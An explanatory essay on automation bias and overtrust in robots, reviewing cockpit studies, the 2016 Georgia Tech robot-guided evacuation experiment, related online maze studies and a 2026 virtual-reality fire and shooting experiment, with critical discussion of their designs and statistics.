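# Automation Bias in Human-Robot Interaction: Why People Defer to Machines They See as Authorities

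## What automation bias is and how a machine comes to hold authority

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the engine monitoring and had begun to recommend what the crew should do. Robots raise the same problem. A robot that guides visitors through a building, or a car that steers itself, gives people a ready answer when they could have looked around instead. Human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave together, borrowed much of its vocabulary for this bias from aviation, and the terms are still easiest to learn from cockpit examples.

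### The cockpit experiments

In an early experiment in 1992, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues tested pilots in a simulator with one engine on fire and a checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the other. Three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist followed the advice, compared with one quarter of those with a traditional checklist (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 2026). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes another simulated flight, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system displayed a false fire message, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that such a message was not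 enough to diagnose a fire.

People also miss things when no computer is helping them, so it was unclear how much of the trouble came from the automation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct comparison of people working with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, details the set-up. Eighty students each sat alone at a screen divided into four. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. In another, they pressed a button each time an aircraft crossing a map reached a waypoint. A third showed gauges, and they pressed a button when a pointer occasionally drifted into a red zone. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events needed a response.

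Half of the students saw messages from an automated aid in the last quarter of the screen, announcing events and recommending what to press. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It displayed nothing for six events that required a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

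Those twelve events correspond to the two kinds of error by which researchers still measure automation bias. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. A commission error is doing what the machine wrongly directs although other evidence contradicts it. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%; students without it missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. One student followed none of them and 23% followed all six. (The 65% has no control group, since nobody can follow a wrong instruction that never appears. It is the contrast between 41% and 3% that isolates the effect of the aid.)

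Students who had the aid scored higher overall, answering an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. A student who followed every recommendation without checking the gauges would have scored 88. So for someone handling a joystick, a map and a row of gauges at once, blind deference was slightly better than working alone, even though it led to the errors.

Deferring to a machine means acting on its direction instead of one's own judgement, and it is an error only when the machine is less reliable than the alternative. In this task the alternative was a busy student's reading of the gauges, which was much less reliable than the gauges themselves. But a student who had looked and seen that a gauge contradicted the message had no good reason to follow the message.

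There is little evidence that professionals do better than these undergraduates, who were pressing buttons with nothing at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in a 1998 study by Mosier's group made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong advice from a computer made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that making the pilots in the 1998 study formally accountable had no significant effect, but that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The second finding came from an analysis done after the fact, so it may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

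### Trust as a belief about risk

To say that these people trusted the computer too much, we need a definition of trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Roboticists still use this definition. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes trust as a belief that the other party will do as expected, and adds that trust hardly matters where there is no risk. Trust in this sense is a belief about risk, so it can be mistaken.

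Aroyo and colleagues take their account of overtrust from the roboticist Alan Wagner and his coauthors. A person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that it will fail, the harm if it does, or both. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this changes a decision.

A person stands in a smoky corridor. A robot points to an unfamiliar door, and the person also knows the way back to the entrance. Put harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The walk back leads through some smoke and costs 6. If the robot is right, the new door is quick and costs 1. If it is wrong, the person gets lost in the smoke, at a cost of 50. Where *p* is the chance that the robot is wrong, the expected harm of following it is

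(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 50 = 1 + 49*p*.

This equals 6 when *p* is about 0.10. Suppose the person thinks the robot fails one time in twenty. The expected harm is then 3.45, which is less than 6, so following the robot looks better. If the robot really fails three times in ten, the expected harm is 15.7 and the person should have turned back. The person's only mistake was the estimate of *p*. A mistake about the harm has the same effect. Someone who knows that *p* is 0.30 but puts the harm of a wrong door at only 10 gets an expected harm of 3.7 and also follows the robot.

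People can also trust a machine too little. A person who has just watched the robot blunder may put *p* at 0.30 when it is really 0.02, and walk back through the smoke at a loss of 6 when following the robot would have meant a loss of about 2. Lee and See call this rejection of a capable machine disuse, and contrast it with misuse, which is inappropriate reliance on one. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on disuse under the name "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid its advice even though it outperforms human judgement. Any claim that people naturally defer to machines has to account for this research.

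Calibrated trust, which lies between the two, matches the machine's reliability at the task. It doesn't guarantee a good result. When *p* is 0.05, following the robot is the right choice, but one person in twenty who follows it will still end up at the wrong door.

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. A night guard who stops looking at the cameras because the alarm has always worked is complacent even on a night when nothing happens. Automation bias appears in a decision, and it requires that contrary evidence be available. Jovchevski and colleagues include this requirement in the concept, so a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments plainly disagree, but not if there is no contrary evidence available. They also exclude people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. Overtrust is a state of belief, which may lead to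 complacency or automation bias, or have no effect if the machine happens to work.

### A mental shortcut or too much trust

Researchers dispute whether overtrust causes automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx of Delft University of Technology find two explanations in the experimental literature. In the shortcut account, which comes from Mosier and Skitka, people avoid mental effort where they can, so they rely on a computer's message instead of checking for themselves. In the overtrust account, people overestimate the machine, perhaps believing it is better than they are, and so give its output too much weight. The accounts differ most clearly when someone defers to the machine after seeing contrary evidence. Overtrust can still explain that deference, but the wish to save effort no longer explains much of it.

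Skitka tested this by removing the effort of checking. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. In the scenario, they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students then chose between the two engines 18 times, and each time the experimenters told them how often each source was right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students went with whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people do not discount evidence in front of them, and that commission errors happen because they fail to look.

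In the car and reactor scenarios, people leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the original flight task, the aid's wrong instructions generally recommended an action, while the gauges indicated none or a different one. Some of that 65% may therefore reflect a preference for action that has little to do with computers.

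The scenarios are weaker evidence against overtrust than they look. Overtrust is a mistake about reliability, and the experimenters told participants the true reliabilities, so the scenarios couldn't detect it. They do rule out a general preference for computers when reliability is equal, at least among students answering a questionnaire with plenty of time.

The flight task is a more direct test because the students had to judge the aid for themselves. They underrated its reliability, estimating that it announced events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Yet they followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, so simple overtrust does not explain their behavior well. Differences between individual students are more consistent with overtrust. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59),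 as did those who felt it took responsibility off their hands (0.66). Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer (−0.44). But the students answered these questions after the flights. Students who kept checking the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes, and so would have rated it lower and followed it less. The last correlation may therefore be a result of vigilance and be weak evidence about trust.

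Jovchevski and colleagues propose that each account is right about different cases. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without checking available contrary evidence. Their example is a study of 120 medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. In strong automation bias, a person has considered the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

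Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form of automation bias with an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own figure for a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved the answer 29 times and made it worse 38 times. One objection is that the experts may have been unsure of themselves, in which case it was sensible to defer to a usually good system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is calibrated depends on the system's performance, as revealed by outcomes, and not on the user's self-confidence. But someone who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will be wrong one time in ten without having trusted it too much, so the 38 bad changes can't all count as bias merely because they turned out badly.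 Their other example is more convincing. A loan officer knows that a scoring system had data on too few applicants with irregular incomes, but still defers to its score for such an applicant. Given what the officer knows, deferring is a mistake whether or not the loan is repaid.

A 2024 money game that they cite comes closer to isolating the machine's influence. Players judged from a stranger's record whether the stranger would cooperate. Among those who thought the stranger very likely wouldn't, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice to cooperate was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The players had already formed a view, so laziness is a poor explanation. But their view was a guess about a stranger, which is much weaker evidence than a gauge that never fails.

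The belief that computers decide better than people probably explains more of people's deference when the contrary evidence is easy to get. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group, in work published in 2000, found only a weak link between this belief and commission errors. In the group's earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted who would follow a computer against the evidence. Checking an exit sign or remembering the door one came in by also takes almost no effort. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, then when people follow a robot despite such evidence, their beliefs about the robot should explain their choice better than reluctance to look does.

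### Authority from expertise and authority from position

Perceived authority comes in two kinds that are easily confused. Authority from expertise is the belief that a machine knows better, as when a driver follows a navigation app into an unfamiliar side street because they assume it has information about the traffic. Authority from position is the belief that a machine is entitled to tell people what to do. Most drivers stop at a red light at an empty crossroads, even though the light gives them no information about whether the road is clear. One explanation that Aviation Today reports for the 1999 results combines both kinds, saying that people conform to authority figures and perceive computers as smarter than their users. The distinction matters because evidence of a mistake should undermine authority from expertise much more than authority from position. The best-known study of authority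 that rests largely on position is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people delivered what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

People see a machine as an expert partly because of its reputation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which most participants, before seeing either at work, expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human assistant. Explaining why the aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even though the experimenters had told them that it made twice as many errors as they did.

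A machine's position of authority usually comes from the institution behind it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many did not consider software that predicts reoffending especially reliable, yet preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of a system named NarxCare may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such cases as automation bias, since the person may be well aware of the machine's limits. But an experiment that records only whether people comply cannot distinguish these cases from automation bias.

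Unlike a cockpit display, a robot can have human-like cues, such as a face, a voice, a name, gestures or eye contact, which lead people to treat it as a person. In the 1990s the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers, even though they know a computer is not a person. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See also start from the premise that people respond to technology socially, and they argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complex to understand completely. Aroyo and colleagues suspect that a human-like robot invites a different kind of trust than a factory robot arm does, and that it tempts people to overestimate its competence.

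That is plausible, but the cues could also pull in different directions. A uniform and a firm voice might suggest a right to give orders, while large eyes and a friendly manner might make a robot seem more like a companion than an expert. Deference also does not require human-like cues. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though it was only a box of text on a monitor.

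## The 2016 Georgia Tech evacuation experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner of the Georgia Institute of Technology described an experiment in which people went where a robot pointed, even though they had exit signs and their memory of the way in to guide them. Roboticists who write about overtrust still cite the paper.

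### The staged fire

Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know what the study was really about. The researchers asked each of them to follow a brightly colored robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, a method roboticists call Wizard of Oz, in which participants believe the robot acts by itself. For some volunteers, the robot went straight to the conference room. For others, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

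While the volunteer sat behind the closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white "arms" to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

The main experiment had 26 participants. Thirteen had seen the robot take a direct route and thirteen had seen it navigate badly, according to Wagner's slides for a later talk, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. All 26 followed the robot, although the team had expected those who had seen it navigate badly to refuse.

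Since nobody had refused to follow the robot, the team tried worse failures on another 16 people. Wagner's slides list five people who met an immobilized robot and six whom the robot guided incorrectly during the emergency. That leaves five for the third condition, in which the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken. The incorrect guidance was the most blatant failure, because the robot pointed to a dark room with no discernible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Some people still followed it, and most of the six did not leave safely through the door they had entered by.

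R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports Robinette's tally for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it for more, and 3 left through the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so of the 16 in the exploratory conditions, 11 followed it, 2 waited and 3 used the marked exit. Most of the six people in the dark-room condition did not use the marked exit, so at most two of the three who did were in that condition. At least one person therefore used the marked exit when the robot had broken down or could not move.

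Overall, 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, including all 26 in the main experiment, but some accounts give different figures. The press release mentions 42 volunteers and then quotes Robinette as saying that all of them followed the robot, which is true only of the main experiment. CBS News reported "all 24 participants". Other accounts say that 95% followed the robot or stayed beside it, but the correct figure is 39 of 42, or 93%.

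A perfect score from 26 people is weaker evidence than it sounds. As an illustration, suppose that each person independently refuses with probability *r*. The chance that nobody refuses is then

(1 − *r*)^26,

which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.11. So the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true refusal rate of up to about 11%. The claim that people follow a robot *after watching it fail* rests on 13 of those people, and the same sum for 13 gives about 21%. Perhaps one person in five would refuse a robot that had just led them in circles. The result does rule out what the researchers had expected, which was that such people would mostly refuse.

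Despite the headlines, the 26 people who followed the robot did not clearly make a mistake. Following it was a commission error only if its direction was wrong, and in the main experiment it directed people to a real exit, while the way back to the entrance was full of smoke. Their behavior looks like overtrust because the robot's earlier mistakes made no visible difference to whether they followed it. The robot's direction was plainly bad at the moment of decision only in the dark-room test, which had just six participants.

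### The same team's experiments on a screen

The researchers had good reason to expect refusals, because they had already seen many in online experiments. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), which reports those experiments, was submitted a year before the staged fire became public. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had to find their way out of a virtual maze that looked like an office. Each person did this twice, in different mazes, and chose each time whether to have a robot guide. A good robot led the way to the exit in about 30 seconds. A bad one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding the exit or went straight to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped.

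In one version of the experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. Among those who chose a robot and got one that performed badly, self-reported trust fell by 53%, yet 42 of 60 chose the robot again in the second maze. Among those whose robot performed well, 25 of 30 chose it again. The difference between the two groups' choices was not statistically significant.

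The other version offered no bonus. Participants read that they were in an emergency and would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds, and a countdown ran in the middle of the screen. Self-reported trust again fell by 53% after participants used a bad robot, but this time about half of them stopped using it, compared with 3% after a good one. People were also warier from the start. About 70% accepted the robot in the first maze, compared with 85% in the money version, and many of those who declined wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. How the robot had failed made no significant difference in either version.

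In the money version, people followed a robot that they said they did not trust, so following the robot in the staged fire may not be evidence of trust either. In their comments, several said they were curious, some thought the robot would do better next time, and some thought a poor guide was better than none. Their behavior alone would have suggested that the robot's failure hardly mattered to them.

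The team then tested whether a robot could regain people's trust, using nearly the same scenario as the staged fire. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had online participants follow a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, by either a direct or a roundabout route. The participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off and that they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the participants who had taken the direct route, 71% followed the robot, compared with 24% of those who had taken the roundabout one.

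In some conditions, the robot that had taken the roundabout route apologized in a speech bubble for being slow or promised to be a better guide. Neither message had a significant effect right after the walk, but either one shown at the moment of the emergency made people about as likely to follow this robot as the efficient one. The message "This exit is closer" did the same, although the exit was no closer and nobody tried to check. An empty speech bubble did not help significantly, so the messages did more than draw attention to the robot. The authors suggest that a promise about "next time" may seem empty because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" is concrete.

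The authors excluded the 29% of participants who could not pick out afterwards what the robot had told them, leaving 319. People in the control groups saw no message, so this check removed inattentive people only from the groups that did. That could make the messages look more effective than they are. Late promises worked significantly better than early ones, but the difference between late and early apologies was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089).

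### Why people followed in the smoke

On a screen, poor guidance to a meeting room cut the share of people who followed the robot from 71% to 24%. In the building, all 13 people followed the robot's directions after a similar walk. The small sample does not explain this difference. If the true rate in the building had been 24%, the chance of all 13 following would have been less than one in 100 million, so something about the situation or the people must have been different.

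In Georgia Tech's release, the researchers guess that the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Neither authority nor time pressure explains the gap very well. The robot in the virtual office also had signs identifying it as an emergency guide and pointed with its arms. Its users had 30 seconds and a running clock, which is at least as much time pressure as an alarm and smoke. If a label and a deadline were enough to make a robot an authority, the online participants should have followed it too.

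A real alarm might still affect people in a way that a countdown does not. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and pliable, reacting to a robot without considering its performance. Wagner therefore argues that researchers must check simulation results against experiments with real robots. In the staged fire, however, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to the slides, although a measure of confusion did change noticeably. People who doubt that there is a fire are probably not following a robot out of terror. Confusion is a more likely explanation, since someone who doesn't know what is going on may well follow the only instruction available.

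According to the researchers' later account, most participants explained that they thought the robot knew something they didn't, or that they assumed nobody would, or could, have programmed it to misdirect people. In these explanations, the robot's authority comes from its perceived expertise. That fits the online participants who accepted, without checking, that an exit was closer, and the idea from cockpit research that beliefs about the machine matter most when contrary evidence is easy to get. But people often make up reasons after the fact, and "it knew more than I did" is an easy explanation to give a researcher who has just revealed that the fire was fake.

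There is a further puzzle. Authority from expertise ought to suffer when the expert gets lost on the way to a conference room. Whether it suffers much depends on how firm the belief was to begin with, as another illustration shows. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a success rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that act roughly like counts of past successes and failures. Suppose that someone's belief about the robot is Beta(9, 1). The expected success rate is

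9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

One failure adds one to the second parameter, and the expected rate becomes

9 / (9 + 2) ≈ 82%.

A person with a belief this firm still thinks the robot will probably be right after seeing it fail. A weaker belief that also starts at 90%, Beta(0.9, 0.1), would drop to 45% after the same failure. So a person can take full account of the failure and still follow the robot. If the person made a mistake, it was being so sure about an unfamiliar machine in the first place.

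Whether to follow a robot with an 82% success rate depends on the alternative. With the invented harm values for the smoky corridor in the previous section, following the robot stopped being worthwhile once the chance of failure passed about 10%. At 18%, the expected harm of following is about 9.9, compared with only 6 for walking back. But if the smoke makes the way back look dangerous enough to raise its expected harm to 15, following is still the better choice. A firm belief in robots would also have led the online participants to keep following the robot on the screen, unless their beliefs were weaker or they had a better alternative.

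Participants in the virtual office had a better alternative to following the robot, a nearby exit with a sign in plain view, and this probably explains more of the gap than authority does. Of the 149 people in the apology study who did not follow the robot, 126 went to that exit and only 11 retraced their steps to the main entrance. According to Wagner's slides, few people in the real hallway noticed the exit sign, because they were focused on the robot. For those who missed it, the remaining option was to go back the way they had come, through a hallway full of smoke. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) warn in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an onlooker may take a decision as a sign of trust when the person felt there was no other option.

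This makes the staged fire look more like the weak form of automation bias than the strong one. Most participants seem to have followed the bright, gesturing robot in front of them without looking further, rather than weighing it against the sign, much as Skitka's students stopped reading their gauges. It is harder to explain this way why people disregarded the robot's poor guidance on the earlier walk, since 13 of them had that in mind, or could have. Evacuees also tend to leave by the door they came in through, as Wagner points out in his slides, so participants who followed the robot went against that habit as well as the robot's bad record.

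Wagner and colleagues conclude from the mazes that people weigh the loss of a bonus and the death of a simulated character differently, and that researchers should compare different types of risk before generalizing about trust. The maze results alone suggest that higher stakes make people less willing to follow a robot that has failed. The staged fire seems to contradict this, unless the participants did not think they were in danger.

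### Trust in the robot or in the laboratory

Perhaps they did not think so because they were taking part in a study in a university building, and the researchers had asked them a few minutes earlier to follow this robot. A participant could reasonably assume that the university would not let anyone come to harm, that the robot was part of the procedure, and that they were being paid $10 to follow it. If so, the experiment measured trust in Georgia Tech rather than trust in the robot.

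The low realism scores support this objection. So does one of the reasons participants gave, that nobody would program a robot to lead people astray, because it expresses trust in the programmers. One participant in the maze studies reported trusting the programmers but not the robot at all. The people recruited online had less reason to feel looked after, since they were at home and had no connection to the university. The "death" they faced was a line of text.

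But the objection is less damaging than it first appears, because a guide robot in an office tower would also belong to someone. Its users would assume that the landlord or the fire service had tested it, and that assumption could mislead them just as badly as a belief in the robot's own intelligence. They would be deferring to the institution behind the robot, which is a kind of authority from position. That could also explain why the bad walk made so little difference, since a robot that gets lost can still be authorized to give directions. The objection does undermine any claim that the robot's appearance or behavior produced the effect. To test that claim, researchers would need to put the same robot in a place where nobody seemed to vouch for it.

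A smaller concern is that a hidden operator steered the robot. If volunteers guessed this, they were deferring to a person. If they didn't, the experiment fairly tests what people do when they believe a robot is acting on its own, but an operator can make a robot appear more capable than current software would. The bad walk was also staged. Real robots fail in messier ways, such as driving into a wall. When the team tried that in a pilot for the maze studies, participants did not understand that the robot had failed.

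A more recent study partly addresses the problem of the small student sample. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes a physical experiment in which Pennsylvania State University researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The study had 112 participants across several conditions, some alone and some in groups, and 95% followed the robot. This makes the high rate of following in 2016 hard to dismiss as a fluke. However, the study adds little evidence on whether people will still follow a robot that has already failed, which was the surprising result in 2016, and its participants had also signed up for a robot experiment.

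The most serious gap in the 2016 design is the lack of comparison groups guided by a person or a plain sign instead of the robot. If a research assistant had led people to the wrong room, walked in circles, and then stood in the smoke pointing to the back exit, and 26 out of 26 had followed the assistant too, the result would reflect how people act in confusing situations rather than anything specific to machines. If they had followed an illuminated arrow just as readily, explaining their behavior would not even require the idea of an authority figure. Because automation bias means deference to machines in particular, the experiment cannot demonstrate it without these comparisons.

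Studies with crowds come closest to filling the gap, and they suggest that evacuees are more likely to follow other people than a robot. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that evacuees tend to form calm, orderly crowds and follow them. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that when participants in a simulation had to choose between a robot and groups of people running towards a different exit, most followed the people. Wagner's 2021 article also describes a physical evacuation test by another group, in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. These set-ups differ greatly, and a simulated crowd has the weaknesses of any screen experiment. Still, a robot that almost everyone follows when it is the only guide in a hallway may have little influence when other people are heading somewhere else.

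The team's later paper, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), describes the influence of participants' prior attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's human-likeness as still speculative. It proposes using virtual reality to study these factors.

*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) favors robots that keep out of evacuees' way over robots that guide them, citing legal liability, ethical concerns, and the risk that people will blindly follow a malfunctioning robot. That is sensible for a robot with no useful guidance to give. But people often stay put when an alarm sounds, and they ignore nearby emergency exits in favor of the familiar entrance. Wagner's slides cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died, as an example of what happens at choke points. A robot that can get nearly everyone to use a different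 door would be valuable in such a fire if it were right. The case against letting it try depends on how often it would be wrong and whether people would notice. The 2016 experiment's evidence on whether people would notice comes from only six people, whom the robot directed toward a dark room.

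## The 2026 virtual fire and shooting experiment

Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis led a virtual reality experiment with 298 students at the University of California, Merced. It was much larger than the 2016 staged fire, and moving the emergency into virtual reality helped it address two weaknesses of that study, in which only six people received plainly bad directions and nobody faced the smoke without a robot. Holbrook and Marghetis published the experiment in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, and news outlets began covering it in December 2026.

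### The virtual building

Hong (홍, 2026) describes the set-up in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the Korean news site Insight. The researchers made a virtual copy of their laboratory, down to a red stapler on a desk. For the fire, a device around the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke, and a heater supplied warmth. For the shooting, the researchers recorded screams and breaking glass themselves. Before either emergency, a robot guided the participant through a building, lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, the robot announced it and told the participant to follow.

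The copied laboratory was meant to make the rest of the virtual world feel real. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, including Marghetis and Alan Wagner of the 2016 team, describes an earlier version with only the shooting, though details may have changed before the final experiment. Participants first met a physical robot, which explained that the study was about robot guides for possible new campus buildings. When they put on the headset, they saw the same room, with the robot in the same spot. They sat in a swivel chair and walked by sliding their feet in special shoes. The robot then sent them to an elevator in a part of the laboratory they had never seen, so as far as they knew, the real laboratory might have one there too.

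The elevator first took participants to a building where nothing bad happened. The robot gave a short tour, reminded participants that they could go anywhere, and followed them while they explored for two minutes. Then it asked them to lead the way out by any exit they liked. Holbrook and colleagues included this step so that participants would not assume the simulation required them to follow the robot. The robot also claimed that its software was separate from the program that chose the buildings and events, which gave participants less reason to think it knew what was coming.

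In the second building, after the tour with the two errors, participants heard gunshots and saw a simulated person shot dead. A large window shattered nearby. The room had a whiteboard big enough to hide behind, and the robot first recommended hiding, although there were exits close by. It eventually tried to lead the participant to a distant exit near the shooter, even though participants had already seen several people escape through the nearby exits. The fire scenario in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* was similar. Smoke filled the building, and simulated people collapsed as the robot led the participant down the hallways, away from clearly marked exits.

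The 2016 experiment left open whether most of the people who followed the robot had made a mistake. In the virtual shooting, the robot's direction was wrong and the evidence against it was hard to miss, so following the robot to the end was a commission error.

### How many people followed

Of the participants whom the robot directed toward danger, 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place. That percentage is a share of this group, not of all 298 students, according to *За роботом хоть в огонь* in the Russian newspaper Podmoskovye Segodnya. All the participants whose robot switched itself off when the emergency began escaped or hid at once.

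A humanoid robot that gestured a lot persuaded 69% of people to follow it. A less human-like robot persuaded 49%, according to Hong, or 46–49%, according to Podmoskovye Segodnya. Since the overall rate of 59% is halfway between 69% and 49%, roughly equal numbers of people probably had each kind of robot.

Some rough arithmetic shows how firm these figures are. Holbrook and colleagues had three conditions in 2023: a humanoid, a less human-like robot, and one that powered down. If the 298 students had split evenly among three such conditions, each would have had about 99 people, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two robots would be

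0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 99 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 99) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.13.

So the humanoid's advantage is probably not due to chance, but it could be anywhere from 7 to 33 percentage points. On the same assumption, although no one headed into danger in the switched-off condition, the true rate at which people do so alone could be as high as about 3%.

About two in five people rejected the robot's directions, and about half did when the robot was less human-like. In 2016, nobody in the main experiment refused. The obvious difference is that the 2016 robot pointed away from the smoke, while this one led people toward flames or gunfire. Evidently, many people who would follow a robot to an unfamiliar door refuse when it leads them toward obvious danger.

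In the news coverage, Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) emphasized that people followed the robot even after watching it lose its way and admit it. But in the 2023 design, every robot that gave directions had made the same two errors. Without a group whose robot found its way, we can't tell whether the errors cut following from 90% to 59% or made no difference. The admissions probably didn't repair much trust, if the Georgia Tech team's online study of early and late apologies is a guide.

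### What the switched-off robot rules out

Unlike the 2016 team, Holbrook's group could say what people would have done without a robot to guide them, because participants in one condition got no directions. In the 2023 version of this condition, the robot said, "There is an emergency, I will power down," and then stood inert. These participants had the same warning and the same building as everyone else.

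Everyone in the switched-off condition found safety, so the exits and hiding places can't have been hard to find. The scene itself also doesn't seem to have drawn people toward the fire or the gunfire out of confusion or curiosity. This condition serves as a control, like the group without an automated aid in Skitka's flight task.

Hong also presents the result as evidence that participants weren't treating the emergency as a game, but that inference is weaker. People playing a video game also take cover promptly when someone shoots at them, because taking cover is part of the game. The switched-off condition shows that participants understood what a sensible person would do and were willing to do it, which they could have done without being afraid.

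Like the 2016 experiment, the 2026 experiment also doesn't show whether the robot being a machine affected the result. Switching the robot off removed an instruction, a companion and a large moving object that people had been watching for several minutes. A student guide who had made the same two wrong turns, or even a recorded voice, might have led just as many people into the fire.

The researchers had introduced the robot as the guide, so cooperative students may also have followed it because they thought the study required them to. That duty ended when the robot powered down. The free exploration in the first building was a good precaution against this sense of duty, though oddly the robot itself told people they were free to leave it. Two minutes of exploring a quiet building may not have undone the impression that the robot was leading a tour.

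It would have helped to include a condition in which the robot stayed on and accompanied participants without giving directions. If participants had still stayed close to it, its company would have been what kept them there. If they had left, the instructions must have mattered.

### A companion or an authority

Holbrook and Marghetis's group favors an explanation based on affiliation, psychologists' term for the pull toward others. In Hong's summary, extreme stress narrows what people see and consider while strengthening a social instinct to lean on others. That instinct misleads people when they treat a machine that makes mistakes as a well-meaning colleague.

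This differs from the explanation the Georgia Tech researchers offered in 2016, when they guessed that the robot had become an authority figure. Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do." If that is why people follow, those who think the robot is intelligent should follow it most, and watching it get lost should make them less willing to follow. If people follow because the robot is officially in charge, their opinion of its intelligence matters less, and so does whether they like it, just as most people will obey a fire marshal they dislike. If people follow out of affiliation, liking should matter, and a robot that resembles a person should have an advantage even when it is no more competent.

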